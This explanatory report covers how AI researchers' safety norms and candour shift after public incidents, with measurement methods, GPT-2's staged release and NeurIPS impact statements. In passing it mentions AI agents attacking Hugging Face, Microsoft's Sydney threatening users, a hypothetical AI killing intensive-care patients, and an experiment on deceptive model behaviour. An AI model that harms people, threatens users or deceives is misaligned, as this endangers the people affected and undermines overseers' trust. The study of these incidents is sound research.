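# How AI researchers' safety norms and candour change after public incidents, and how the change is measured

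## What counts as a change in norms or candour

AI researchers' safety norms are their shared expectations about how to handle the risks of their work, for instance that someone should check a dangerous result for possible harm before publication. Their candour is how closely what they say about risk, in public or to their employer, matches what they privately believe or know. Both can change after a public incident, meaning a failure, harm or controversy involving AI that became widely known, whether or not it hurt anyone. There have been several since 2019, when OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages for fear of misuse. Google dismissed the leaders of its AI ethics team in 2020 and 2021, and in July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

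After a public incident, AI researchers often speak differently about risk, and their institutions announce new rules. These changes are hard to interpret because beliefs, speech, rules and conduct can each change without the others. For example, a company can publish a stricter release policy while its engineers work as before, and an engineer can voice a fear they have held for years only after newspapers have raised it.

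### Norms, attitudes, rules and practices

In *The Rules We Live By*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that enough members of a group know of and prefer to follow on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). For some people, the second belief is enough only if they also think others may punish a breach. Suppose a researcher asks a colleague to probe a model for misuse before release. She is following a norm if she does so because she believes that other teams do the same and that they would hold it against her if she didn't. If she lost either belief, she would no longer want to do it.

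The definition leaves out a researcher's own opinion of whether such checks are right. Most surveys measure opinions of this kind, which are attitudes, but attitudes predict conduct badly. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, notes that many social psychology studies find no correlation between what people personally think is right and what they do, even for something as basic as honesty. Behaviour does correlate with what people believe their group thinks is right. So if 80% of researchers said in a survey after an incident that laboratories should review models before release, the result would show their attitudes but be only weak evidence of a norm.

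Norms also differ from written rules. They are informal, as are the penalties for breaking them, which range from gossip to ostracism. A laboratory's release policy isn't law, but it is codified. Bicchieri gives the example of the workplace, where contracts formally regulate the relation between employer and employee, but reputation and other informal sanctions usually have more influence. A laboratory can therefore have either a policy or a norm without the other.

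Practice means what researchers and laboratories actually do. A widespread practice need not be a norm. People brush their teeth whether or not they expect others to, and if every laboratory tests its models only because it fears its own customers' lawyers, the testing is common practice but not a norm. The difference depends on whether each laboratory would continue if the others stopped. A norm can also affect behaviour when people are rarely seen following it. *The Rules We Live By* cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and create a debt. The norm of returning favours shaped what they did, though an observer would hardly ever have seen anyone obey it. Similarly, a researcher who quietly drops a project to avoid a review would be responding to a norm without visibly following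 it.

Bicchieri also uses game theory to show why norms can appear or collapse quickly. Suppose two laboratories each choose between reviewing a model and rushing it out. Each does best by rushing while the other reviews, second best if both review, third best if both rush, and worst if it reviews alone. Each does better by rushing whatever the other does, so both rush and get their third-best result. Once a norm of review exists, the ranking changes. Mutual review becomes the best result and mutual rushing the second best, while rushing when the other reviews drops to third because it now brings disapproval. There are now two stable outcomes, in which both laboratories review or both rush, and which one occurs depends on what each expects the other to do. An incident could therefore start or end a norm by changing those expectations, without changing anyone's values.

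Measuring a norm takes at least two questions. *When in Rome* describes a method in which one group reads a short scenario and reports what a person should do. A second group then guesses what most of the first group answered, and earns money for guessing right. The first group's answers measure attitudes, and the second group's guesses measure normative expectations. The first group isn't paid for accuracy, so its members may give the respectable answer instead of their own view. Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough (2022) set out to assess this threat in *Measuring Norms*. The method also leaves out empirical expectations, which need a further question about what colleagues actually do.

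### How candour can change while belief stays put

The economist Timur Kuran worked out the mechanism for political revolutions. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, separates a person's private preference, the position they would take in a secret ballot, from the public preference they let others see. When the two differ he calls it preference falsification. In his model a person picks a public position y so as to maximise

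V = R(y) + N(y | x)

where R is the reputational reward for being known to hold y, and N is the satisfaction of integrity, which shrinks as y moves away from the private view x. With only two camps, a person sides openly with the critics when

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

Here S is the share of others the person expects to find among the critics, F is the reward for belonging to the critics, f is the reward for belonging to the loyalists, and x is the person's private view, from 0 (loyal) to 1 (critical). As S grows, the left side rises and the right side falls, so people with increasingly mild private doubts join the critics.

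In a hypothetical group of five researchers, all are privately worried. The first two would each speak up if they expected 20% of the group to be speaking, the third at 40%, the fourth at 60% and the fifth at 80%. Nobody starts because nobody else is speaking. Then an incident makes speaking slightly less awkward for the first researcher, whose threshold drops to zero. Once the first speaks, the second does too, which is enough for the third, and so on until all five have spoken. An outsider sees five new critics, although nobody's private opinion has changed.

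Kuran's model assumes that private preferences stay fixed, so it can't show that people in any real case learned nothing. It does show that a surge of speech is poor evidence that they learned something. Silence is also poor evidence of what people think. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study found him very secure. The model also covers only opinions, while candour among AI researchers includes sharing what they know. An engineer may talk freely about the long-term dangers of AI but keep quiet about a failure her employer has not disclosed.

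### Four explanations of the same change

If twice as many laboratory researchers call their own technology dangerous in the month after an incident as before, they may have revised their estimates because the incident showed them a behaviour they had thought unlikely. In that case, the change should appear in what they say privately as well as publicly, and it should be small among people who already knew what the incident revealed.

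Researchers who first voice a safety concern after an incident may have held it all along and only now feel free to say it. Hiding one's real view in this way, called preference falsification, often goes with pluralistic ignorance, in which many people hold a view but keep quiet because they wrongly think few others share it. Bicchieri cites a set of interviews from Oregon in the early 1970s in which every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple but guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Preference falsification can also occur without this error. A researcher may know that her colleagues agree with her and stay silent because her employer would punish her. Publishing a staff survey would help where researchers misjudge their colleagues' views, but would do very little where they fear punishment.

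A third possibility is that different people are now speaking. Worried staff may leave and talk to reporters, new staff may arrive, journalists may call different experts, or a different kind of person may answer surveys after the incident than before it (non-response bias).

Researchers may also speak strategically after an incident. Kuran describes supporters of the Shah who switched sides as his defeat came to look likely, which is preference falsification in the opposite direction. A researcher who privately thinks an incident trivial may call it alarming because alarm has become the respectable position or because it helps the case for rules that would burden a competitor. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that organised groups often work to enlarge or contain an issue after natural disasters and industrial accidents.

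In pure form the explanations predict different patterns, provided someone has asked the same people both anonymously and by name.

| Explanation | Anonymous answers of the same people | What they say under their own names | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| They learned something | More concern | More concern | May stay as it was |
| They feel free to speak | No change | More concern | Narrows |
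| Different people are speaking | No change | No change in any one person | No change |
| Speech has become strategic | No change | Shifts towards whatever the audience rewards | Usually widens |

Real cases mix these categories. The second and fourth rows are the hardest to tell apart from outside, because in both, people express more concern publicly while their private views stay the same. Distinguishing frankness from posturing requires measuring those private views.

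### Focusing events and the dispute over warning shots

Political scientists have studied for decades how sudden events change what governments pay attention to. John Kingdon argued that problems need a push to get noticed, and *During Disaster* (2021) quotes his list of possible pushes: a crisis or disaster, a powerful symbol, or a policy maker's personal experience. Birkland (2018) considers this list too broad. Mowl (2005), in *Disaster Politics and Agenda Setting*, summarises Birkland's own definition of a focusing event as one that is sudden and rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, concentrates the harm in one place or community, and becomes known to the public and policy makers at the same time. Birkland's study of disasters and accidents found that most such events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field.

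AI incidents may not fit the "simultaneous discovery" part of this definition as well as the other parts, because a laboratory's staff may know about a failure days or months before anyone outside does. If their views changed during that time, a survey that measures change from the date of the news story will not record the change.

People who worry about AI speak of "warning shots", smaller disasters that would alert the world before a large one. Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks this hope is misplaced. In *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) argues that an event moves only people who already know that it would count as evidence of danger, recognise it quickly, and can see what to do next. Others are left confused. She imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. The first reports blame power cuts and bad firmware,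 and by the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has moved on. Her real example is an Anthropic experiment on deceptive behaviour in a model. By her account, the safety community had agreed beforehand that such a finding would be a reason to stop, but when it came, the experts argued over whether it was what they had meant.

A comment beneath Elmore's essay quotes a sharper objection from the writer Gwern, made after Microsoft's chatbot Sydney threatened users in 2023. Gwern argues that calling an event a warning shot is already a conclusion about it, so people who promise to worry after a warning shot are promising only to be convinced by whatever convinces them. A near miss supports "that was close" and "nothing happened" equally well. Another commenter, Stefan Torges, replies to Elmore that shocks do create opportunities for policy, and that ChatGPT set off a burst of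 policy-making even if not much of it lasted.

Birkland's definition avoids the circularity in Gwern's. He defines *potential* focusing events by features of the event itself, such as its suddenness and the harm it does, so researchers can check separately whether an event changed anyone's mind.

In other technologies, the response to an incident has not always matched the harm it did. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists the cloning of Dolly the sheep, along with mad cow disease, as a cause of a steep rise in European opposition to genetically modified crops, though the cloning hurt nobody and had little to do with crops. The theory that COVID-19, which killed millions, escaped from a laboratory led to no significant change of policy. Medical scandals are the nearest parallels for the conduct of researchers. In 1972 the press exposed the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left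 hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The United States then passed the National Research Act of 1974, which led to review boards for research on human subjects at federally funded institutions. The Act changed written rules, but the list doesn't cover what medical researchers came to believe. The list also consists of events that activists were able to use, so it can't show how often an accident passes without effect.

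Elmore's evidence is mostly her own experience and her reading of past debates, and as a campaigner she has a stake in the issue. Still, her claim is testable. If she is right, an incident should affect researchers who already had a view of AI risk more than those who had none.

### What each measuring design can detect

Most of the numbers on AI researchers' opinions come from repeated cross-sections, which are surveys that put the same question to a new sample each time. They show whether the group's opinions have changed, but they don't show whether individuals changed their minds or different people answered. A panel can distinguish the two because it surveys the same people again. However, people drop out of panels, and after an incident at a laboratory, those most affected may have quit and no longer answer at their old address.

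Pairing each person's answers before and after an event helps separate changes of opinion from changes in who responded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a small study at Harvard that did this. On 11 March 2026, Kestin and Soares polled the audience at a book event before and after a 13-minute talk, a moderated conversation of about 35 minutes and some questions. The speaker was Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the book was his own *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The poll asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both times, and their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of these 89, 29 went up, 6 went down and 54 stayed in the same band. Another 40 people answered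 only the first poll and 24 only the second. If the polls had been unlinked, it would have been impossible to tell how much of the rise came from that turnover.

People new to the subject changed their estimates most. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about it, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while of the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. This looks like the opposite of Elmore's prediction, but a talk supplies an interpretation, which she says a raw incident lacks. The participants were also not AI researchers (only 8 of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers in any field), and all had chosen to attend. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard a speaker argue that there is danger may feel pressure to report more of it. There was no comparison group, and because the second poll came straight after the event,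 the study can't show whether the shift lasted.

Interviews capture researchers' reasons and what they expect of colleagues, which fixed questions mostly miss, but hindsight distorts the answers. Kuran argues that people project later trends back into the past, so a revolution nobody foresaw comes to seem inevitable. Similarly, a researcher who says after an incident that she was always worried may sincerely misremember. Interviews from before the incident are far more useful, but they rarely exist.

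A dated document preserves the wording in use when it was written. Analysts code documents by sorting passages into fixed categories, ideally with two readers working separately and comparing results. This method detects changes in written rules and official language. It detects changes in practice only where the documents record what people did, as incident logs do, and even then only what somebody chose to write down.

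Resignations, signatures on open letters and leaks are behavioural traces. They are better evidence of conviction than a survey answer because they involve personal sacrifice or risk. But they come only from people who can accept that sacrifice or risk, and a signature also depends on who was asked. If 50 people at a company of 2,000 sign a letter, the other 1,950 may disagree, may be afraid, or may never have seen it.

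Survey researchers use the list experiment to measure things people won't admit to. Half the sample, chosen at random, sees four harmless statements and reports only how many are true of them. The other half sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I have kept a safety concern from my manager." If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.2, the sensitive statement is true of an estimated 30%, and no respondent has had to admit to it directly. The method assumes that the extra statement doesn't change the answers to the other four. Asking a separate sample the question directly gives a rough measure of candour. If 10% admit to it and the list implies 30%, about 20% are hiding it. If the direct figure rises to 25% after an incident while the list figure stays at 30%, people have become more candid without changing their conduct.

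This method makes the estimate less precise. With 200 people in each half and answers that typically vary by about one statement, the 30% has a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way. A change between two such surveys would have to be close to 30 points for anyone to be confident of it, and few laboratories have enough safety staff to get much more precise estimates.

### Finding a comparison group

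Even a perfect before-and-after measure can't show what would have happened without the incident. Researchers usually estimate this with difference-in-differences. Suppose the share of laboratory staff who are concerned rises from 30% before an incident to 50% after it, while the share among academics rises from 30% to 40%. The analyst treats the academics' 10-point rise as the general drift of opinion, subtracts it from the laboratory staff's 20-point rise, and attributes the remaining 10 points to the incident.

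The subtraction works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel and the incident did not affect the academics. The second condition is weaker, because academics hear about public incidents too. If 6 of their 10 points were a reaction to the news, the general drift was only 4 points, the incident moved laboratory staff by 16, and the estimate of 10 is too low. The method then measures how much more the incident moved one group than the other. If the academics had reacted more strongly than the staff, the result would be negative even though the incident had alarmed both groups.

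People also move between the groups being compared. Suppose 30 of 100 laboratory staff and 30 of 100 academics are worried, and ten of the worried staff leave for universities after the incident. Concern falls to 20 out of 90 (22%) in the laboratory and rises to 40 out of 110 (36%) among academics. Difference-in-differences on two cross-sections gives an effect of about minus 14 points, even though nobody changed their mind. A panel that followed the ten would reveal the mistake. Without one, the analyst needs to know at least how many people left and where they went.

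## GPT-2's staged release and publication norms, 2019

OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages to write text by predicting one word after another. It announced the model on 14 February in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) and published a technical paper and a small version of the model with the announcement. It withheld the full version, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online or mass-produce abuse and spam.

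OpenAI called the release an experiment and said it wasn't sure that withholding the full model was right. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model anyway, but expected that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the issue. At least inside OpenAI, the idea of publishing less came before the controversy. OpenAI had predicted in its charter, written nearly a year earlier and quoted in its explanation of the decision, that safety and security concerns would reduce how much it published.

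Most of the field expected openness. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) point to researchers' backlash against a new closed-access journal, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and to conferences that had begun to demand code and data. They also note that few researchers always published everything another group would need to run their systems. Partial release was already common, usually for practical or commercial reasons, but OpenAI was unusual in giving possible misuse as its reason.

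### Objections to the release

Many critics doubted OpenAI's motives. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under embargo, and on 14 February a burst of stories described an AI too dangerous to release. The Next Web, a technology news site, suggested that the headlines should have read "OpenAI improves machine learning model for text generator". According to Fortune (2025), critics, including many academic AI researchers, called the claims of danger overblown or disingenuous, and some asked whether the claims were a publicity stunt. The press campaign doesn't settle this charge of strategic speech, since a laboratory that sincerely feared misuse would also want journalists to hear the warning.

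Other critics thought the policy would damage research whatever OpenAI's motive. Without the full model, data and code, outsiders could not rerun the experiments or look for faults in the model. According to VentureBeat, Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at Nvidia, argued that withholding the model would hurt the students and academics with the fewest resources and do little to stop malicious people from building a copy. Her argument has some force because retraining a model costs money, which is a bigger obstacle for a graduate student than for a government propaganda office.

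The evidence of danger was also thin. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, took no position on whether withholding the model was right, but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

OpenAI had defenders too. *The Gradient*, an online magazine about AI, ran an appeal to open-source the model and then a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, which argued that fake media had never been so easy to make. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI told VentureBeat that they weren't highly confident the good uses would outnumber the bad. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published on the website of the research group fast.ai, made a case for release but took no position on whether OpenAI should have released the model. Researchers were divided, and nobody had counted how many held each view.

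### Nine months from the small model to the full one

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes. Size here means the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training.

| 2019 | Largest public version | What OpenAI reported at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Fear of misuse, with no cases yet |
| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train a model of this size; selected partners get the larger ones |
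| August | 774 million | More than five groups have replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | No strong evidence of misuse |

The partners were research groups at four universities and institutes, and their findings offered little reassurance. In August OpenAI reported a Cornell study in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions of GPT-2 that produced propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but the company thought a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy.

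OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, partly because the last increase in size had made its text only slightly more credible. Readers rated the credibility of the 355-million-parameter version at 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version at 6.72 and the full model at 6.91. Other organisations had also published larger models since August, so OpenAI was withholding little that others didn't already have. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete test case of a staged release.

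*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI staff looked for misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring public websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They found people discussing how to misuse the model, but no working code and no large-scale abuse. They believed that press coverage of the launch had prompted the discussion, which had declined by mid-May. They could not observe governments or sophisticated criminals, and they expected staged release to affect mainly attackers with low or middling skills, conceding part of Anandkumar's point.

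The same authors wrote that the threat from less skilled attackers was not as immediate as they had thought. This is a dated record of researchers becoming less concerned about a risk. In 2025 OpenAI went further and in effect argued that some of its old critics had been right. Fortune reported that Brundage, who had left the company by then, accused it of rewriting its safety history. His defence of the 2019 decision after leaving is slight evidence that the decision was sincere, although his own reputation was at stake.

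### What the 2019 survey measured

The best figures on what researchers thought come from Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They ran their survey from 16 September to 13 October 2019, when OpenAI had released the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 but not the full model. They emailed 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Most had published there in 2018, and another group had published there in 2015 and answered an earlier survey in 2016. Of those emailed, 524 (17%) completed at least part of the questionnaire, and one in ten respondents won a $250 gift card.

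Zhang and colleagues asked whether research institutions should practise pre-publication review, which they defined as a strong norm or policy of serious and informed discussion about the ethics of publishing. Of the respondents, 20% strongly agreed and 39% somewhat agreed, which together make the 59% that other writers usually quote. Support was higher among people who knew more about AI safety or wanted it to have higher priority.

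They also asked how openly researchers should share seven parts of their work, showing each respondent three at random. The six answers ranged from "it doesn't matter" to "it must be shared every time". Of those asked about a high-level description of the methods, 84% chose the strictest answer, compared with 22% of those asked about the trained model. Respondents generally thought researchers should be encouraged, but not obliged, to share code, training data and models. Academics and industry researchers did not differ significantly.

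Each person saw three of the seven items, so at most about 225 people rated any one of them, and the 84% and the 22% have a sampling margin of error of roughly 5 points either way. Non-response could matter far more. The 59% who supported review come to about 310 people. Support among everyone contacted would be 10% if all those who ignored the email opposed review and 93% if they all favoured it, though neither extreme is plausible. Zhang and colleagues found that respondents were more likely than non-respondents to be academics and had somewhat lower citation scores, but they saw no worrying bias overall. Their check covers traits that anyone can look up online, so it can't show whether people who cared about ethics were more likely to answer a survey about it.

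The results fit OpenAI's actions fairly well. OpenAI published its methods, which most respondents considered compulsory, and withheld the trained model, which few thought had to be released. The results can't show whether GPT-2 changed the field's expectations, because there are no earlier figures to compare with the 59% and the 22%. Nobody had asked these researchers the publication questions before February 2019. Researchers may have accepted unreleased models for years, which would fit Whittlestone and Ovadya's remark that few groups published fully runnable systems every time.

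The survey has one figure with an apparent baseline. In 2019, 68% of respondents wanted AI safety research to have higher priority than it had, compared with 49% in the 2016 survey, the first in the AI Impacts series. Zhang and colleagues describe this as significant growth, but add that different definitions may have caused it. The 2016 questionnaire defined safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI rather than improving its capabilities, and one of its examples was research on long-term existential risk. The 2019 version defined it as making AI systems "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at doing what their operators intend. An engineer who dismisses existential risk but wants more robust systems could have answered no in 2016 and yes in 2019 without changing her mind.

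Giving a random half of the 2019 sample the old definition would have shown how much of the 19-point gap came from the wording. Some respondents had also taken part in 2016, so in principle their answers could be compared over time, but because the definition had changed, any difference could reflect a change of opinion, the new wording, or both. Even if the wording had stayed the same, a 19-point rise over three years would have had many possible causes besides GPT-2. Zhang and colleagues recommend panel studies for future work.

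All these questions also measure attitudes, so the survey shows that many researchers would have welcomed a norm of review, but not whether one existed.

### Attempts to make a norm

OpenAI had said in its announcement that the field would have to face the question of publication norms, and it tried to start that work itself. In March 2019 it hosted a discussion with the Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil society groups. In June the two began a project on how researchers should decide what to publish. Solaiman and colleagues report that some Partnership members were soon testing processes based on the project. Salesforce used one in deciding to publish its text generator CTRL.

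Whittlestone and Ovadya tried to make the argument more precise. In their view, people who disagreed about GPT-2 usually held different beliefs about three matters: the risks of release and of secrecy, whether withholding works, and how soon much more dangerous systems will arrive. Someone who thinks GPT-2 harmless may still favour restraint as practice for a later model. They then listed five questions for the field:

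- What options exist for releasing research? (These vary in what is released, when and to whom.)
- When should each option apply?
- What process should decide?
- Who should take part in the decision?
- Who should manage and pay for all this?

OpenAI consulted widely about GPT-2 but answered all five questions itself. Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that established institutions do part of this work in biology and computer security.

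Later proposals tried to take some control over access away from the developer. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" that would choose who gets early access to a model. The board is meant to make auditors more candid, since those who depend on a company for access may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results.

*Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020), by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, drew on two workshops the institute held with the Partnership on AI in May 2020. More than a year after GPT-2, the institute found existing norms fragmented and in many cases contradictory. It recommended expert panels to help with publication decisions, and networks of peers who would consider a model's effects from different social positions. It said reviewers should ask about risk and demand more of riskier papers. It also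 said researchers should publish their expected results and social effects before starting a project, and should be allowed extra pages for negative results. It wanted every conference to require broader impact statements, as NeurIPS had just begun to do.

Other groups responded in different ways in 2019. Hugging Face, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, adopted similar staged releases. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, trained his own copy of GPT-2 and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to researchers. In *Addendum*, a note on the model's quality, he said one reason was that releasing it would undermine his overall message. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. Leahy comes closest to following a norm in the strict sense, because other people's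 views changed what he did. Most of these cases come from OpenAI's own reports, though, and OpenAI had a reason to notice groups that followed its example.

A norm also depends on people knowing what others are doing, and commercial secrecy hindered this early on. Solaiman and colleagues noted that the effect of one laboratory's decision often depends on the decisions of others, but they largely could not find out how far other groups had got with replications. OpenAI said in August 2019 that such conversations were difficult because they required talking candidly about proprietary systems and because nobody knew whom to approach.

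### Access and secrecy after GPT-2

From 2020 OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, through an interface instead of repeating the full cycle. Users sent text to OpenAI's computers and received text back, but never held a copy of the model. This lets a company charge users and cut off those who abuse the model. It cannot cut off users who have downloaded a copy. Several groups had replicated GPT-2 within months, whereas openly published models similar to GPT-3 took more than two years to appear.

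The old complaint about reproducibility became more concrete when researchers relied on interfaces to use models. In 2023 OpenAI withdrew Codex, a model for writing code, and gave researchers less than a week to switch to another model. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* explains that work that relied on Codex could no longer be reproduced.

Some developers continued to publish weights, the learned parameters that let anyone run a model on their own computers. Staging such a release delays access to the weights only if they stay secret until the planned date. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted launch.

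With GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI withheld the description of the model as well. Its technical report omitted the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications", as quoted by Vice. In a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 84% of respondents thought that researchers must always share at least a high-level description of their methods.

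In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists, reported that DeepMind had also tightened its vetting of papers. The sources said this was meant to protect the company's lead. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) covers the story and an outside critic's reaction. Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026) adds, from the same reporting, that DeepMind had placed a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive generative AI papers, and that papers exposing weaknesses in its products had become harder to publish. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research.

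### Safety or commercial secrecy

The two explanations predict different behaviour. A laboratory worried about misuse should withhold whatever would help an attacker and loosen its restrictions when the danger looks smaller. It should also publish the faults it finds in its systems, after a delay if an attacker could exploit them. A laboratory worried about rivals should withhold whatever would help a competitor for as long as it is valuable, and should be especially reluctant to publish embarrassing results.

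By this test, GPT-2 looks mostly like a safety decision. OpenAI withheld the trained model that spammers needed but published the method that competitors needed. It released the model after studying misuse and finding little. Withholding the data and training code is consistent with either a safety or a commercial motive. The timing also leaves some room for doubt, because OpenAI announced in March 2019 that it would become a "capped-profit" company, and the publicity was useful to it whatever its intentions.

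OpenAI's motive for secrecy about GPT-4 is more ambiguous. Paying customers could use the model while competitors could not learn how OpenAI had built it, as one would expect if the motive were commercial. But someone who fears a race to build dangerous systems would also want to keep the method secret. OpenAI cited both motives, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

The evidence suggests that DeepMind delayed publishing research for commercial reasons rather than for safety. An embargo could serve safety, since computer security researchers also delay publishing vulnerabilities, but the scientists who described DeepMind's embargo said its purpose was competitive. They were anonymous, and some had left the company, but Demis Hassabis, who then ran DeepMind, gave a similar reason on the record. He told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI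 progress*, that there was "so much commercial pressure" that companies could no longer share some research as openly, which he called a shame but understandable. He didn't cite safety, although it would have been a more flattering explanation.

Researchers' departures are weaker evidence. Nolan reports that, according to the analysis firm Zeki Data, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder links the losses to the publication rules. If he is right, many researchers still valued openness enough to change jobs for it. But current and former staff also mentioned rivals' cash offers, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. And 14% of those who left in the latest year went to OpenAI, which had refused to publish even the size of GPT-4.

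Commercial secrecy therefore explains the later retreat from openness better than safety concerns do, but GPT-2 remains the clearest case of a laboratory withholding a model for fear of misuse. Whittlestone and Ovadya warned in 2019 that laboratories might cite the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep their advances to themselves. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute proposed recording which papers reviewers reject as too risky. Such records would help detect such excuses if laboratories also kept them for internal reviews and included their commercial reasons for withholding work.

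## Required impact statements at NeurIPS, 2020–2021

In early 2020 the AI conference NeurIPS began requiring every submitted paper to include a statement of its possible effects on society. This was a mild form of the pre-publication review that most respondents to Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey had supported. Researchers published almost 1,900 statements in the first year. NeurIPS then relaxed the requirement, which gives a rough test of whether researchers had formed a habit or were only complying.

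### The controversies behind the rule

No single incident led to the requirement. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) describes growing recognition of harm from both working systems and published research. It cites, among other works, Virginia Eubanks's book on tools that profile and police the poor and the 2020 open letter "Abolish the #TechToPrisonPipeline".

Research methods had also caused disputes. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2015 study of internet censorship that collected data through the browsers of thousands of people without their knowledge. After a long debate, the networking conference SIGCOMM published the paper with a note at the top about the ethical controversy.

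Brent Hecht and other computer scientists proposed in 2018 that peer reviewers should expect authors to discuss negative effects, so the idea is older than GPT-2. The NeurIPS organisers gave a general reason for adopting it, saying that machine learning increasingly affected society and researchers therefore had to consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure". This episode can't show how an incident alters norms, because there was no sudden event to date the change from. It is better evidence of how a rule affects the way researchers write.

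### What NeurIPS asked for, and how ethics review worked

Authors had to include a statement on the ethical aspects and future social consequences of their work, good and bad. The statement didn't count towards the page limit, and authors of very theoretical papers could write that it was not applicable. The organisers asked reviewers to check whether authors had addressed these issues adequately, but promised not to reject a paper solely because of its statement.

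The forum post *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement* quotes the 2020 call as allowing rejection on ethical grounds, whatever a paper's scientific quality. Technical reviewers flagged papers that raised ethical concerns, and the organisers sent those with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. Only 13 of more than 9,000 submissions reached the advisers. NeurIPS rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic data. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) says that NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds until 2021. The wording of the call and the four rejections suggest that NeurIPS was barred only from rejecting a paper because of its impact statement.

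In 2021 NeurIPS reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions for ethics review. The conference recruited 105 ethics reviewers and sent them every flagged paper, including those likely to be rejected on technical grounds. In *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021), the chairs describe the process as "educational, not prohibitive". They rejected one paper in the main track on ethical grounds and conditionally accepted eight, and all eight eventually appeared.

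Ethics flags were inconsistent. As part of a wider experiment, two committees separately reviewed the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 and the other 22, but they had only 3 in common. Random flagging would have given an overlap of about 0.6 papers, so the committees shared some idea of what counted as an ethical problem, but not much. When two ethics reviewers read the same paper, both saw no ethical issue in about 35% of cases, and they disagreed in another 26%. A NeurIPS author in 2021 would have found it hard to guess what reviewers expected.

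### What authors wrote in 2020

Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The mean length was 169 words and the median 138. The shortest statements were just "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, was 4,337 words. NeurIPS had pointed authors to a 191-word example, and some authors closely followed the four prompts in the template.

Ashurst and colleagues counted any statement of more than 60 words as a real attempt and read the 361 shorter ones to find authors who had opted out. They classed 185 (10%) as opt-outs, including 45 of 74 ambiguous cases. The figure could be from 7% to 11%, depending on how the ambiguous cases are classed. Opt-out rates differed between fields by much more than this.

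| Main subject area | Papers | Opted out | Mean length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 125 | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 1,898 | 10% | 169 |

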